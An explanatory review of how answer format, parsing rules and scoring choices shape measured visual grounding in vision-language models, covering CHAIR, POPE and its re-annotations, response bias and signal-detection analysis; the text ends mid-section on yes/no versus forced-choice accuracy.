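# How answer format changes measured visual grounding in vision-language models, and why evaluators query one image at a time

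## What grounding means and how a model's reply becomes a score

*VHELM* (2024), a broad evaluation suite, defines a vision-language model (VLM) as one that takes images and text as input and produces text. Grounding means connecting words to what is in an image: whether a thing is present, where it is, or which image a description refers to. Researchers measure it by asking a model questions about images and checking its replies against known answers. Because the model can reply only in text, they must also choose an answer format: yes or no, an option letter, a list, free text or coordinates. That choice can raise or lower a model's score even when its perception has not changed.

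Suppose a model receives three photographs and the description "a dog on a beach", and is told to return a list of the photographs that match. It replies with a paragraph that describes a dog running along the shore in the first photograph, a dog in a garden in the second, and a dog asleep on the sand in the third. A person can tell from this that the first and third photographs match, so the model identified the scenes correctly but didn't answer in the required format. A scoring program that expects a list finds none and records a zero, the same score it would give a model that mistook the garden for a beach.

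Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, had pairs of VLMs play a game from *The PhotoBook Dataset* (2019). Each model held three photographs and had to work out through conversation which of them its partner also held. Every turn had to be one JSON object (text with named fields that a program can read), with a field for the number of the image under discussion. The final answer had to be a list of three letters such as C, D, C, for "common" and "different". The models often left the image number field empty while writing "Image 1 is..." in the message, so Imai and colleagues used rules to extract the references from the messages. In a hand check of 50 rounds, the extraction had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.55, meaning that almost everything the rules extracted was right but they missed nearly half of the references.

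### What benchmarks test under the name of grounding

*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of grounding. In the narrow sense, a model receives a phrase that describes exactly one thing and must find the region of the image that contains it, a task called referring expression comprehension. The broad sense covers identifying objects, regions or concepts in response to a description, question or instruction. Benchmarks for the broad sense test at least four different abilities.

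The simplest test is for presence, with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces the POPE benchmark, which is built from such yes/no questions. A test of location requires a more detailed reply. Many VLMs write a bounding box as plain digits, for example 142, 67, 298, 134, and the evaluator compares it with the correct box. *MM-Conv* (2026), which tests references that people make in conversation about 3D scenes, uses the common measure for this comparison, intersection over union. This is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

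A model may also have to choose the image that someone means. *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding* (Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a reference game. One model receives three images and describes the first. A second model receives the same three, possibly in another order, and must pick the one described. The pair scores 1 if the pick is correct and 0 otherwise, so a poor description and a poor choice can produce the same score.

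The fourth ability is building shared reference in dialogue. Here grounding means reaching common ground, which linguists define as what both partners believe and know each other to believe. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, varied how much of a description the model received at the start and how much it had to obtain by asking. Models have largely saturated the standard one-shot benchmarks, but all eight that they tested in this setting scored below the human players. Even in the most favourable comparison, GPT-5.5 trailed the humans by 25 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 7. Accuracy was lowest when a model started with no description.

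A good score in a dialogue game does not prove common ground, either. In 56 of the 150 rounds that Imai and colleagues examined, the two players had identical correct answers, so copying the partner's guesses would help. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.1 points higher, out of 6, in those rounds than in the others, while the difference for human pairs was under 0.1.

### From image to score

Evaluation follows the same steps for every grounding ability, and answer format affects each of them. The evaluator supplies images and a prompt, the model generates text, a program called a parser extracts an answer from the text, another program compares that answer with the correct label, and the evaluator averages the results.

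Answer format first affects the score through the prompt. EmoNet-Face-HQ is a benchmark of 2,500 generated portraits, each rated on 40 emotions by four psychology experts. One of its prompts requires ratings for exactly 25 emotions per face. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* that a model that finds only three emotions must make up ratings for 22 more, and each made-up rating counts against it. On the five emotions that the experts agree on most, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with this prompt, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.432 with a second prompt, which dropped the requirement and added worked examples.

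A fair comparison of answer formats has to keep the input fixed, including whether images are combined into one picture or sent separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, showed models frames from simple grid-world games and asked whether the player had reached its goal. GPT-4o recognised 28% of the successful games when the frames came as one composite picture and 78% when they came as separate images. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 18 games, and prompt wording and run dates may also have differed.

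A vision encoder cuts each image into small patches and turns them into vectors. A connector passes these to a language model, which writes the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For reasons that have little to do with the image, the reply can hit its length limit before it reaches an answer, or repeat one token without end. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) found that small open language models generally became worse at following output instructions after researchers turned them into VLMs with common training data. Adding explicit format instructions to the training data reduced this decline.

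A parser then extracts the answer from the reply. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) describes a typical parser for multiple-choice questions. It searches the reply for the pattern "Answer: X". If that fails, it takes the first standalone letter from A to D, and if that also fails, it accepts a reply that consists of a single letter. The second rule finds the answer in many informal replies, but it can also misread a reply such as "A closer look suggests C", which would count as A unless another check prevents it.

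A stricter parser avoids such accidents but rejects more correct answers. *MedVision* (2025), a benchmark of measurements on medical images, accepted only text between two prescribed tags. It concluded that this mixed up "the inability to measure and the inability to follow the output format", and had a language model reread the rejected replies. It sorted replies into four groups: an answer in the expected format, an answer in another format, no answer, and undetermined. The paragraph about the dogs belongs in the second group, but a scorer that only marks replies right or wrong would count it as wrong, just like a reply with no answer.

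Even after successful extraction, comparing the reply with the label can penalise a correct answer for its wording. Shiono and colleagues give the example of a movie review labelled "positive", for which a model replies "the movie review is positive." Exact match, which requires the two strings to be identical after some cleaning, gives this reply 0. The F1 score is more lenient and combines precision and recall. One of the four words in the cleaned reply is in the label, so precision is 1/4. Recall is 1 because the reply contains the label's only word. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.4.

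The last step is to average the scores, and evaluators must decide how to treat replies that the parser could not read. The assembly benchmark counts them as wrong. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) leaves them out, on the grounds that including them would count a fault in text generation as a fault in grounding. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) uses both conventions, in different parts of the paper. The choice can have a large or small effect. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), counting non-answers as wrong lowered the accuracy of Gemma-4-26B from 68.8% to 67.3%. It lowered the accuracy of a control system, which often replied by requesting the image, from 55.3% to 49.8%.

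### Joint answers and polling

The list of matching photographs in the opening example is a joint answer, meaning one reply that covers several images, objects or questions. Joint answers require fewer queries and let the model compare the items, but they also make every item's score depend on the same reply. *WorldPhy* (2026), which tests whether models can judge the physical plausibility of robot videos, collects verdicts on seven dimensions in a single reply. If the parser cannot read the reply, all seven verdicts are invalid, and each counts as an error in the accuracy score. In the benchmark's F1 score, an invalid verdict counts as a miss if the correct label is positive and is ignored if the label is negative, so the same unreadable reply affects the two scores differently.

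The alternative is polling, in which the evaluator asks the model a series of short closed questions, each in its own query, and combines the answers. Li and colleagues introduced the term for asking many yes/no questions about one image, such as "Is there a chair?" and "Is there a car?" Per-image polling, which is a description and not a standard name, means asking one question about each image in a set separately. In a paper, "polling" without further detail usually refers to questions about a single image, as in POPE.

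For the three photographs, per-image polling means three queries, each with one photograph and the question of whether it shows a dog on a beach. The evaluator, not the model, assembles the list. An unreadable reply loses one verdict instead of three. Because the model never sees the photographs together, this method works for "a dog on a beach" but not for "the darker of the two beaches", which requires comparing photographs.

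### Splitting a score into two factors

A format failure is a reply that the scoring program cannot read as an answer, whatever the model perceived. The valid-reply rate is the share of replies that it can read, and conditional accuracy is accuracy over those replies only. If N replies include V valid ones, of which C are correct, then C/N = (V/N) × (C/V). So whenever invalid replies count as wrong,

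scored accuracy = valid-reply rate × conditional accuracy.

If a model judges any single photograph correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three photographs in a set right 73% of the time (0.9³). Suppose it is asked about all three at once, and a fifth of its replies are unreadable and count as wrong. If those replies concern sets no harder than the rest, the score drops to 58% (0.8 × 73%). The model's perception is the same throughout. The first drop comes from requiring three correct judgements at once, and the second from broken formatting.

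An evaluator who gave partial credit for each photograph would report 0.8 × 90% = 72% for the model with the broken replies, almost the same as the all-three score for the model whose replies are all readable. That all-three score assumes, for convenience, that errors are independent. It would be 90% if errors always affected all three photographs in a set, and 70% if no set contained more than one error.

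Zhang and colleagues asked models to describe a single game frame as a JSON object and gave partial credit from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similarly low averages over all 144 frames, 0.168 and 0.186, but for different reasons. The parser could read only 30 of Gemini's replies, which averaged 0.807, while it could read 141 of Claude's, which averaged 0.190. After the researchers repaired Gemini's output pipeline, 99.3% of its replies were readable and its overall score rose to 0.788. Its conditional score, the average over readable replies, changed little, from 0.807 to about 0.79.

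Some benchmarks use the product as their main score. Hakimov and colleagues count any game in which a player breaks the format rules as not played, then multiply the percentage of games played by the average quality of play in the rest. In their results, quality alone would be misleading. The open model InternLM-XC had an average quality of 84.0, close to Claude 3.5's 84.7, but it completed only 2.56% of the reference games, or about ten out of 390. Its overall score was 17, compared with 81 for Claude. The formula is still in use, and *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) points out that a game a model never completes is left out of its quality average. Over several games, the product is therefore a summary index, and the exact identity above no longer holds.

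Conditional accuracy has a related weakness when the valid replies are not a random sample. In one task of *OmniScore-Bench* (2026), which tests the reading of musical scores, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 60 valid replies out of 125 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 108. Scoring only the valid replies therefore compares the models on different sets of questions, and the benchmark's documentation warns against using these scores as a replacement ranking.

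A readable reply can also understate what a model perceived. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to find 196 targets in each of 12 images. It found every target in ten images and returned an empty list for the other two. An empty list can be a valid answer, so these failures may not lower the valid-reply rate. But a model that found all 196 targets in ten images probably perceived some of the targets in the other two.

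Hallmen and colleagues measured this hidden loss on the emotion portraits. They kept the images, the expert ratings and the agreement measure, but replaced the written list with a separate yes/no question for each emotion, scored by the probability the model assigned to "yes". Across eleven open-weight models, average agreement with an individual expert on the five most reliable emotions rose from 0.425 to 0.553, compared with 0.468 between two experts. About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the rest from reading a probability instead of a printed answer. Three of the four experts had marked elation as present in one portrait. Gemma-4-12B omitted it from its written list of ten emotions for that portrait, although its probability of "yes" for elation was higher there than on 84% of the images. The advantage was much smaller on real photographs of people posing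 one of six expressions. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points on average and fell for two of the eleven models.

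## Why yes/no polling replaced free captions in 2023

Hallmen and colleagues' yes/no questions follow a polling design that Li and colleagues proposed in 2023 to replace caption tests. Until then, researchers usually tested for object hallucination, in which a model reports objects that are not in an image, by asking the model for a caption and checking the objects in it against a list. Li and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on how they asked for the caption.

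### How CHAIR scores a caption

The caption test is called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

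In one of their examples, a model captioned a photograph of a woman on the phone and wrote that she was sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. The caption mentions three objects (a woman, a phone and a bench) and one is false, so its CHAIR_I is 1/3. Its CHAIR_S is 1 because the caption contains at least one false object.

Both formulas need a program that finds objects in free text. Rohrbach and colleagues limited theirs to the 80 kinds of object labelled in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. A further rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. To determine which objects are really in the image, the program combines MSCOCO's labels with the objects that people named in their own captions of the image. The labels alone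 are not enough because MSCOCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, although people call both "table". When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one of these two sources, the program counted some objects that were in the image as hallucinations.

Li and colleagues used CHAIR to evaluate five VLMs on 2,000 MSCOCO images, with two prompts that mean almost the same thing: "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image".

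| Model | CHAIR_I, "short caption" (%) | CHAIR_I, "brief description" (%) | Average caption length under each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 2.6 | 2.5 | 8.5 and 7.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 24.7 and 116.2 |
| LLaVA | 10.5 | 18.8 | 64.3 and 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1 | 18.2 | 11.6 and 45.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8 | 30.2 | 35.8 and 98.5 |

LLaVA hallucinated less than MultiModal-GPT under the first prompt and more under the second. The share of LLaVA's captions with at least one false object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Some of that rise would occur even if the error rate per object stayed the same, because longer captions mention more objects. If each mentioned object has an independent 10% chance of being false, 27% of captions with three objects contain an error, and 47% of captions with six. CHAIR_I, the share of mentioned objects that are false, has no such built-in link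 to length, and length does not explain its changes well. MiniGPT-4's captions became almost five times as long and its CHAIR_I rose by 2.5 points, while LLaVA's captions grew by about 40% and its CHAIR_I rose by 8.3 points.

LLaVA may really have invented more objects when asked for a description, so CHAIR may have scored the captions correctly. But a researcher who wants to rank models needs a result that does not depend on whether the prompt says "caption" or "description". CHAIR also does not penalize omissions, so a model can score well by naming one obvious object and stopping, and InstructBLIP's captions were only about eight words long.

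Researchers still use CHAIR, with precautions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) gives every model the same request for a detailed description and a 512-token limit, although one model can still write much more than another. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) also reports how many of the objects in the image the captions mention, which shows when a model avoids errors by writing little.

### How POPE works

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) replaces the caption with yes/no questions about single objects. Li and colleagues took 500 MSCOCO images, each with more than three labelled objects. They wrote six questions per image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so the correct answer is yes half the time.

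They chose the absent objects in three ways, which give three versions of the test with 3,000 questions each:

- In the random version, they drew any objects that the image does not contain.
- In the popular version, they took the three most frequent objects in the whole dataset that are missing from this image.
- In the adversarial version, they took the three missing objects that most often appear together with the objects in this image, such as a keyboard where there is only a laptop and a mouse.

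The last two choices were based on the errors models made in captions. For the four models that hallucinated most, 42% to 55% of the false objects in an average image were among MSCOCO's ten most frequent objects. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the false objects were among the ten that most often accompany one. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE*, a re-annotation of the benchmark, that the questions about present objects are the same in all three versions. The 9,000 questions that papers often cite therefore include the same 1,500 questions three times.

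Li and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the yes-rate, with F1 as the main score. Precision is the share of yes answers that are correct, recall is the share of present objects that receive a yes, and the yes-rate is the share of all questions that the model answers with yes.

| Model | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial | Yes-rate, random to adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
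| InstructBLIP | 89.29 | 83.45 | 78.45 | 55% to 69% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.86 | 72.21 | 71.37 | 55% to 67% |
| LLaVA | 68.65 | 67.72 | 66.98 | 95% to 99% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 68.06 | 66.79 | 66.82 | 96% to 99% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 66.68 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 100% |

The design worked as intended with InstructBLIP. The model recognised 93% to 94% of the present objects in every version of the test, but its precision fell from 85% when the absent objects were chosen at random to 68% when they were chosen adversarially. The extra errors were false positives for objects that would have suited the scene.

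The lower three rows are harder to interpret. A program that answers yes to every question without looking at the image has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. The three models scored within two points of that, so their answers are weak evidence of what they perceived. At least 81% of the objects in LLaVA's captions were in the image, which would be strange if the model judged nearly every object it was asked about to be present. Its yes answers look more like a response bias, a tendency to give one answer regardless of the image.

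### The evidence that polling is more stable

Li and colleagues gave two main reasons for preferring polling. Yes/no answers are easy to identify, so the evaluator needs no complex parsing rules. The model also writes no caption, so the wording of the instruction and the length of the caption should not influence the result.

Li and colleagues tested how prompt wording affects POPE and CHAIR scores on LLaVA, using four phrasings of the POPE question and four caption prompts. The POPE F1 scores were 68.65, 66.83, 66.67 and 67.58, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Across the caption prompts, CHAIR_I ranged from 10.5 to 18.8, with a standard deviation of 3.22. They concluded that POPE is the more stable measure.

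But LLaVA was a poor choice for this test. With the standard phrasing it answered yes to between 95% and 99% of the questions, depending on the version, and a model that always says yes scores 66.67 however the question is phrased. All four of LLaVA's scores are within two points of that value, and "Have you noticed..." produced it exactly. A small spread is expected from a model whose answers barely depend on the question, so it is weak evidence that POPE is stable for models whose answers do. InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 would have made a better test.

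*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) reports a small test with a more discriminating model, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral. The model answered 500 adversarial questions in two prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds a question. F1 was 87.2 with the first template and 86.2 with the second, but the yes-rate fell from 54.6% to 41.4%. The paper's figures imply that false alarms fell from 45 to 10 while missed objects rose from 22 to 53. F1 barely changed because the additional missed objects offset most of the reduction in false alarms, though that reduction is large for a hallucination benchmark.

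A more drastic change in how the question is presented can make polling fail. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) printed the question inside the image instead of sending it as text. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 55.0% and its yes-rate rose to 99%, while Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.3%.

F1 can also rank models in the wrong order. To show that POPE works without human labels, Li and colleagues used SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, to list the objects in each image. On the adversarial questions built from these labels, MiniGPT-4 answered 61.9% correctly and LLaVA 49.8%, no better than chance. Yet LLaVA had the higher F1, 66.4 against 62.7, because it answered yes 99% of the time.

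### Reading a yes or a no

The claim about parsing holds up better, except when a reply contains neither "yes" nor "no", a problem Li and colleagues themselves warned about. Such replies were rare in Pham and Schott's *H-POPE* (2024), an extension of POPE. InstructBLIP gave no clear answer to 66 of 91,912 questions, LLaVA to 58 and mPLUG-Owl to 417.

An evaluator can still misread a clear answer. Some programs compare the scores that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its first token, instead of searching the reply for a word. A model's vocabulary contains several versions of each word, with or without a capital letter and with or without a space in front. Jayakumar and Thilak found that LLaVA-1.5-7B always answered with the capitalised versions that begin with a space, so a program that compared the lower-case versions without a space was comparing tokens the model never produced. In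 the adversarial version, that program read 924 of the model's 1,644 no answers as yes. F1 fell from 82.2 to 76.1 and the yes-rate rose from 45% to 76%, although the model's answers were the same.

Searching a model's output for "yes" or "no" can also produce wrong scores. For InstructBLIP, Jayakumar and Thilak's search program returned an F1 of 66.67 on all three versions of POPE, while the first-token scores gave between 81.8 and 88.2. The text it searched did not start with the answer, so the program took a "yes" or "no" from the wrong place. The F1 alone cannot distinguish this fault from a model that answers yes to everything.

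The method of reading answers matters because the improvements that researchers report on POPE are often small. Jayakumar and Thilak collected six papers that try to reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The papers' adversarial F1 scores for the unmodified model range from 73.5 to 82.1, and none of the papers states how the answers were read. The reading method could explain this range, but so could differences in prompts or numerical precision. Five of the six papers report a gain smaller than the 6.1 points that the reading method alone can produce. These gains may still be real, since the papers may have used a sound method throughout.

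### Whether polled answers agree with captions

A better argument for POPE than the stability test is that models' yes/no answers largely match their free captions. Li and colleagues checked this on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, the two models with a reasonable balance of yes and no answers. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445, of which 5 appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP answered yes for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 answered yes for 961 of the 1,034 in its own captions.

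This is evidence that the answers reflected something about the image, at least for these two models. The first pair of numbers is weaker evidence than the second, because a short caption leaves out most objects whether or not the model would answer yes when asked about them. MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned 73 objects that did not receive a yes, but only 5 of those received a no. Li and colleagues do not explain the other 68, which may have received replies without a clear yes or no.

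Newer models contradict their own captions more often. *VOPE* (Long, Shan and colleagues, 2025) had eight models describe 5,000 MSCOCO images, extracted the objects from each caption and asked the same model whether each object was in the image. The models answered no for between 3.7% (LLaMA3.2-Vision) and 16.0% (Qwen3-VL) of the objects they had mentioned.

When a caption and a polled answer disagree, the image labels can show which is wrong. Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" when polled about 15.2% of the objects in its captions, but according to the labels, 43.6% of those objects were in the image. So the caption was right and the polled answer wrong for about 6.6% of all the objects it mentioned, and the reverse was true for about 8.6%. Polling corrected more errors than it introduced, but treating the polled answers as the model's true perception would have underestimated what it detected in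 a sizeable number of cases.

### POPE since 2023

Those comparisons assume that POPE's labels are correct, but many are not. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-label all 500 images. Of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For instance, a scooter counted as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Of the questions labeled "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous, often because the original annotators had overlooked a person in the background or something mostly hidden.

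Because the errors are so uneven, correcting them changed the ranking of the 17 models Neuhaus and Hein tested. By F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model had answered yes to 54% of the original questions and the larger one to 44%. Under the old labels, a model lost a point for correctly denying that the scooter was a motorcycle, while a model inclined to say yes gained one. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions, yes was the right answer to only about 43% of the remaining questions.

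The corrected labels also show how little room the original test leaves for improvement. In the random version, about 4.8% of all labels are wrong and 7.6% of the questions are ambiguous. A model with perfect vision that matched the official answer on half of the ambiguous questions would score about 91%. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, scores 92.1% on this version, 89.1% on the popular version and 87.6% on the adversarial one. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses POPE as its "near-ceiling" task. Neuhaus and Hein acknowledge that the corrected labels do not solve this problem, since many models already recognise more than 90% of both present and absent objects. They recommend also using tests with harder absent objects.

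The adversarial version can still reveal differences. Ding and Zhang tested DeepEyes-7B, a model trained to zoom in on parts of an image before it answers. The zoom tool raised its accuracy from 89.5% to 92.1% in the random version but lowered it from 87.3% to 81.8% in the adversarial one. They note that a zoomed view tends to make models report absent objects. Other changes barely affect the results. *BEFORE THE FLIP* found that adversarial F1 stayed between 82.5 and 83.2 across 12 ways of storing a model's weights at reduced precision, although the scores behind the answers shifted. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), moderate damage to the image also had relatively little effect on most models.

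*Mask What Matters* (2026) describes a common version of POPE that adds images from two other datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, bringing the total to 27,000 questions. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) drops POPE's fixed list of 80 objects. For each image, a language model proposes 50 objects that could plausibly appear in a given scenario, then labels them as present or absent using a list of what the image contains. Half of the final questions are about objects in the image, a quarter are about random absent objects, and a quarter are about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the image.

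H-POPE makes the questions harder. Pham and Schott ask first whether an object is present and then about its colour, material or shape. In their most difficult version, the false attribute belongs to something else in the same image, so a model may have to decide whether a road sign is green when only the tree is. InstructBLIP had the best overall accuracy, scoring 76.8% with random false answers (85.8% on objects and 72.2% on attributes) and 67.5% when the false attributes came from the same image.

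H-POPE shows that response bias depends on the type of question as well as on the model. mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 92–93% of questions about objects, much as it had in 2023, but to only 38–45% of questions about attributes. Pham and Schott also found similar results whether they asked all the questions about an image in one chat or asked each one separately, even though the chat kept the model's earlier mistakes in its context.

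## What the arithmetic of each answer format predicts

Simple arithmetic predicts much of how response bias affects the score in each answer format. It also shows how much a single model's scores can differ between two formats.

### Scores that require no perception

Suppose exactly one of six images matches a description. A model that picks an image at random is right 16.7% of the time. If the evaluator instead asks about each image separately and scores each yes-or-no answer, a program that always answers no gets five of the six right, an accuracy of 83.3%, without finding the matching image. A program that always answers yes scores 16.7%, and one that flips a coin scores 50% on average. If only a fully correct set of six answers counts, the coin-flipper's average score drops to 1.6% (1/64) and both constant programs score 0.

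F1 is zero for a model that always answers no, but it can be high for one that always answers yes. If yes is the correct answer to a share p of the questions, always answering yes gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 66.7% on a balanced test such as POPE, 28.6% on the six images, and 84% on a test where 72% of the correct answers are yes.

In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a floor for most of their tasks, the best score that a rule can reach without the image. Half of their classification images show chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates, so answering "Chordata" every time gives 50% on questions about the phylum. Three of 18 models scored lower. On beetle measurements, guessing the same length and width for every beetle comes within 20% of the true value 41% of the time, and 15 models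 did worse. Each bird photograph had labels for 312 attributes, but most attributes are absent from any one bird, so always answering "no" would have scored well on yes/no questions about each attribute. The researchers instead asked multiple-choice questions, such as what colour the wing is.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates an observer's ability to tell two cases apart from its tendency to say yes. The theory assumes that each image gives the observer some evidence that an object is present. The amount of evidence varies from image to image but tends to be higher when the object is there. The observer answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

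In the standard version, the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for images with the object and one for images without it. Sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, calls a positive c conservative because the observer needs more evidence before it says yes.

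Both values follow from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of present objects that receive a yes, which is the same as recall. The false-alarm rate F is the share of absent objects that receive a yes. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

The criterion alone can change a score substantially. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) simulated an observer with fixed sensitivity and false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%. For an object detected with d' = 1, those rates imply hit rates of 17%, 39% and 77%. On a balanced test, accuracy would be 57%, 64% and 69%, and F1 would be 28%, 52% and 71%. F1 varies far more than accuracy and is highest when the observer says yes most readily.

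Jayakumar and Thilak tried two prompt templates on POPE. Their counts imply that d' was 2.27 with one template and 2.55 with the other, a difference that could be noise in a sample of 500 questions. The criterion moved from −0.22 to +0.48, which is too large a change to be noise. So the template mainly changed how readily the model said yes. *Represented but misread* (2026) found the same pattern in language models that judged texts. Changes meant to affect response bias mostly moved the criterion, and sensitivity stayed roughly constant. The paper concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt.

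Response bias also affects comparisons between models. Rayeed and colleagues showed models two photographs side by side and asked whether they showed the same individual animal. On randomly chosen pairs, Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B had almost the same sensitivity (d' of 0.70 and 0.66), but their accuracies were 63.6% and 55.9%. At its measured sensitivity, Qwen2.5-VL-3B would have scored about 63% without response bias. In an extreme case, *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) asked models whether a visual illusion was present. The models nearly always said yes, so they were nearly perfect on genuine illusions and well below chance on images altered to break the illusion.

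The formulas assume the two curves have the same width. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that in human detection tasks the evidence often varies more when the target is present. If so, the equal-width formula makes a strict observer look more sensitive than a lenient one with the same perception.

### More information can change the bias as well as the perception

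*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) tested shared reference with 13,077 yes/no judgements on transcripts of the MapTask, in which one person guides another along a route and neither can see the other's map. The maps differ slightly. If the guide's map has two vans and the guide mentions "the parked van", the partner may be thinking of the other one. The model reads the dialogue and decides whether both people mean the same landmark, which they do in 72.1% of cases. Constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens a model may produce, ensured that every reply was a valid yes or no.

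For each expression, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B the dialogue from its beginning, either alone or with both maps:

| | Dialogue only | With both maps |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 for yes and the F1 for no) | .591 | .671 |
| Accuracy | .614 | .737 |
| Yes-rate | .515 | .727 |
| Recall on matching cases | .590 | .822 |
| Recall on non-matching cases | .677 | .518 |

Always answering yes would give an accuracy of .721. The model did worse than that without the maps and only slightly better with them. Li, Gatt and Poesio conclude that the maps improve the overall result but make the model too ready to assume a shared understanding. The recalls support both conclusions, since they imply that d' rose from 0.69 to 0.97, a gain in discrimination, and that the criterion moved from +0.12 to −0.44, a shift toward answering yes.

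A common measure of bias would not have shown the second change. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) subtracts the share of questions whose correct answer is yes from the yes-rate. With the maps, the result is 0.727 − 0.721, or almost zero, because the model made about as many false yes answers as false no answers. But far fewer cases had no as the correct answer, so the model's error rate on those cases was far higher. Leaning towards yes can still improve accuracy when most cases match. To maximize accuracy, an observer with the same d' who knew that 72% of cases match would lean further towards yes than this model did.

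Giving the model the dialogue from its beginning instead of a short excerpt raised macro-F1 by .152 without maps and by .078 with both maps. Under signal detection theory, the recalls imply that d' without maps was 0.70 with the excerpt and 0.69 with the longer text, so the whole gain came from a less strict criterion. With maps, d' rose from 0.62 to 0.97. If the two distributions have unequal widths, the comparison without maps could hide some real improvement, since the model was very strict with the short excerpt. Even so, the larger macro-F1 gain without maps is poor evidence for Li, Gatt and Poesio's inference that a model with maps benefits less from the dialogue.

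Irrelevant pictures also had a strong effect. Replacing the maps with blank grey images lowered the yes-rate to .184. The implied criterion rose from +0.12 without any image to +1.06, while d' fell only from 0.69 to 0.57. Written descriptions of the maps gave yes-rates of .675 to .716, close to those with the real maps, so the content of the maps, not the presence of an image, caused the shift towards yes. Adding the maps raised the yes-rate of four of the five models tested but lowered that of Qwen3-VL-4B from .368 to .225.

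The study also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence (the probability it gave to its answer) matches its accuracy. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. With both maps, the overall error fell from .249 to .174. It fell from .263 to .094 on matching cases but rose from .235 to .403 on non-matching cases.

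These figures show that the model was often confidently wrong, but they add little to the recalls. Average confidence with the maps was .912, and subtracting the two recalls from it gives .090 and .394, nearly the reported errors. A model that is about equally confident in all its answers would show this pattern even if the maps only shifted its threshold. Li, Gatt and Poesio nevertheless regard the figures as their strongest evidence that the maps also create false certainty.

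### The same perception in yes/no questions and forced choices

For an observer without response bias, the accuracy of a yes/no answer depends only on d'. The threshold lies midway between the two bell curves, d'/2 from each centre. Accuracy is the share of each curve on the correct side of the threshold. This share is Φ(d'/2), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x.

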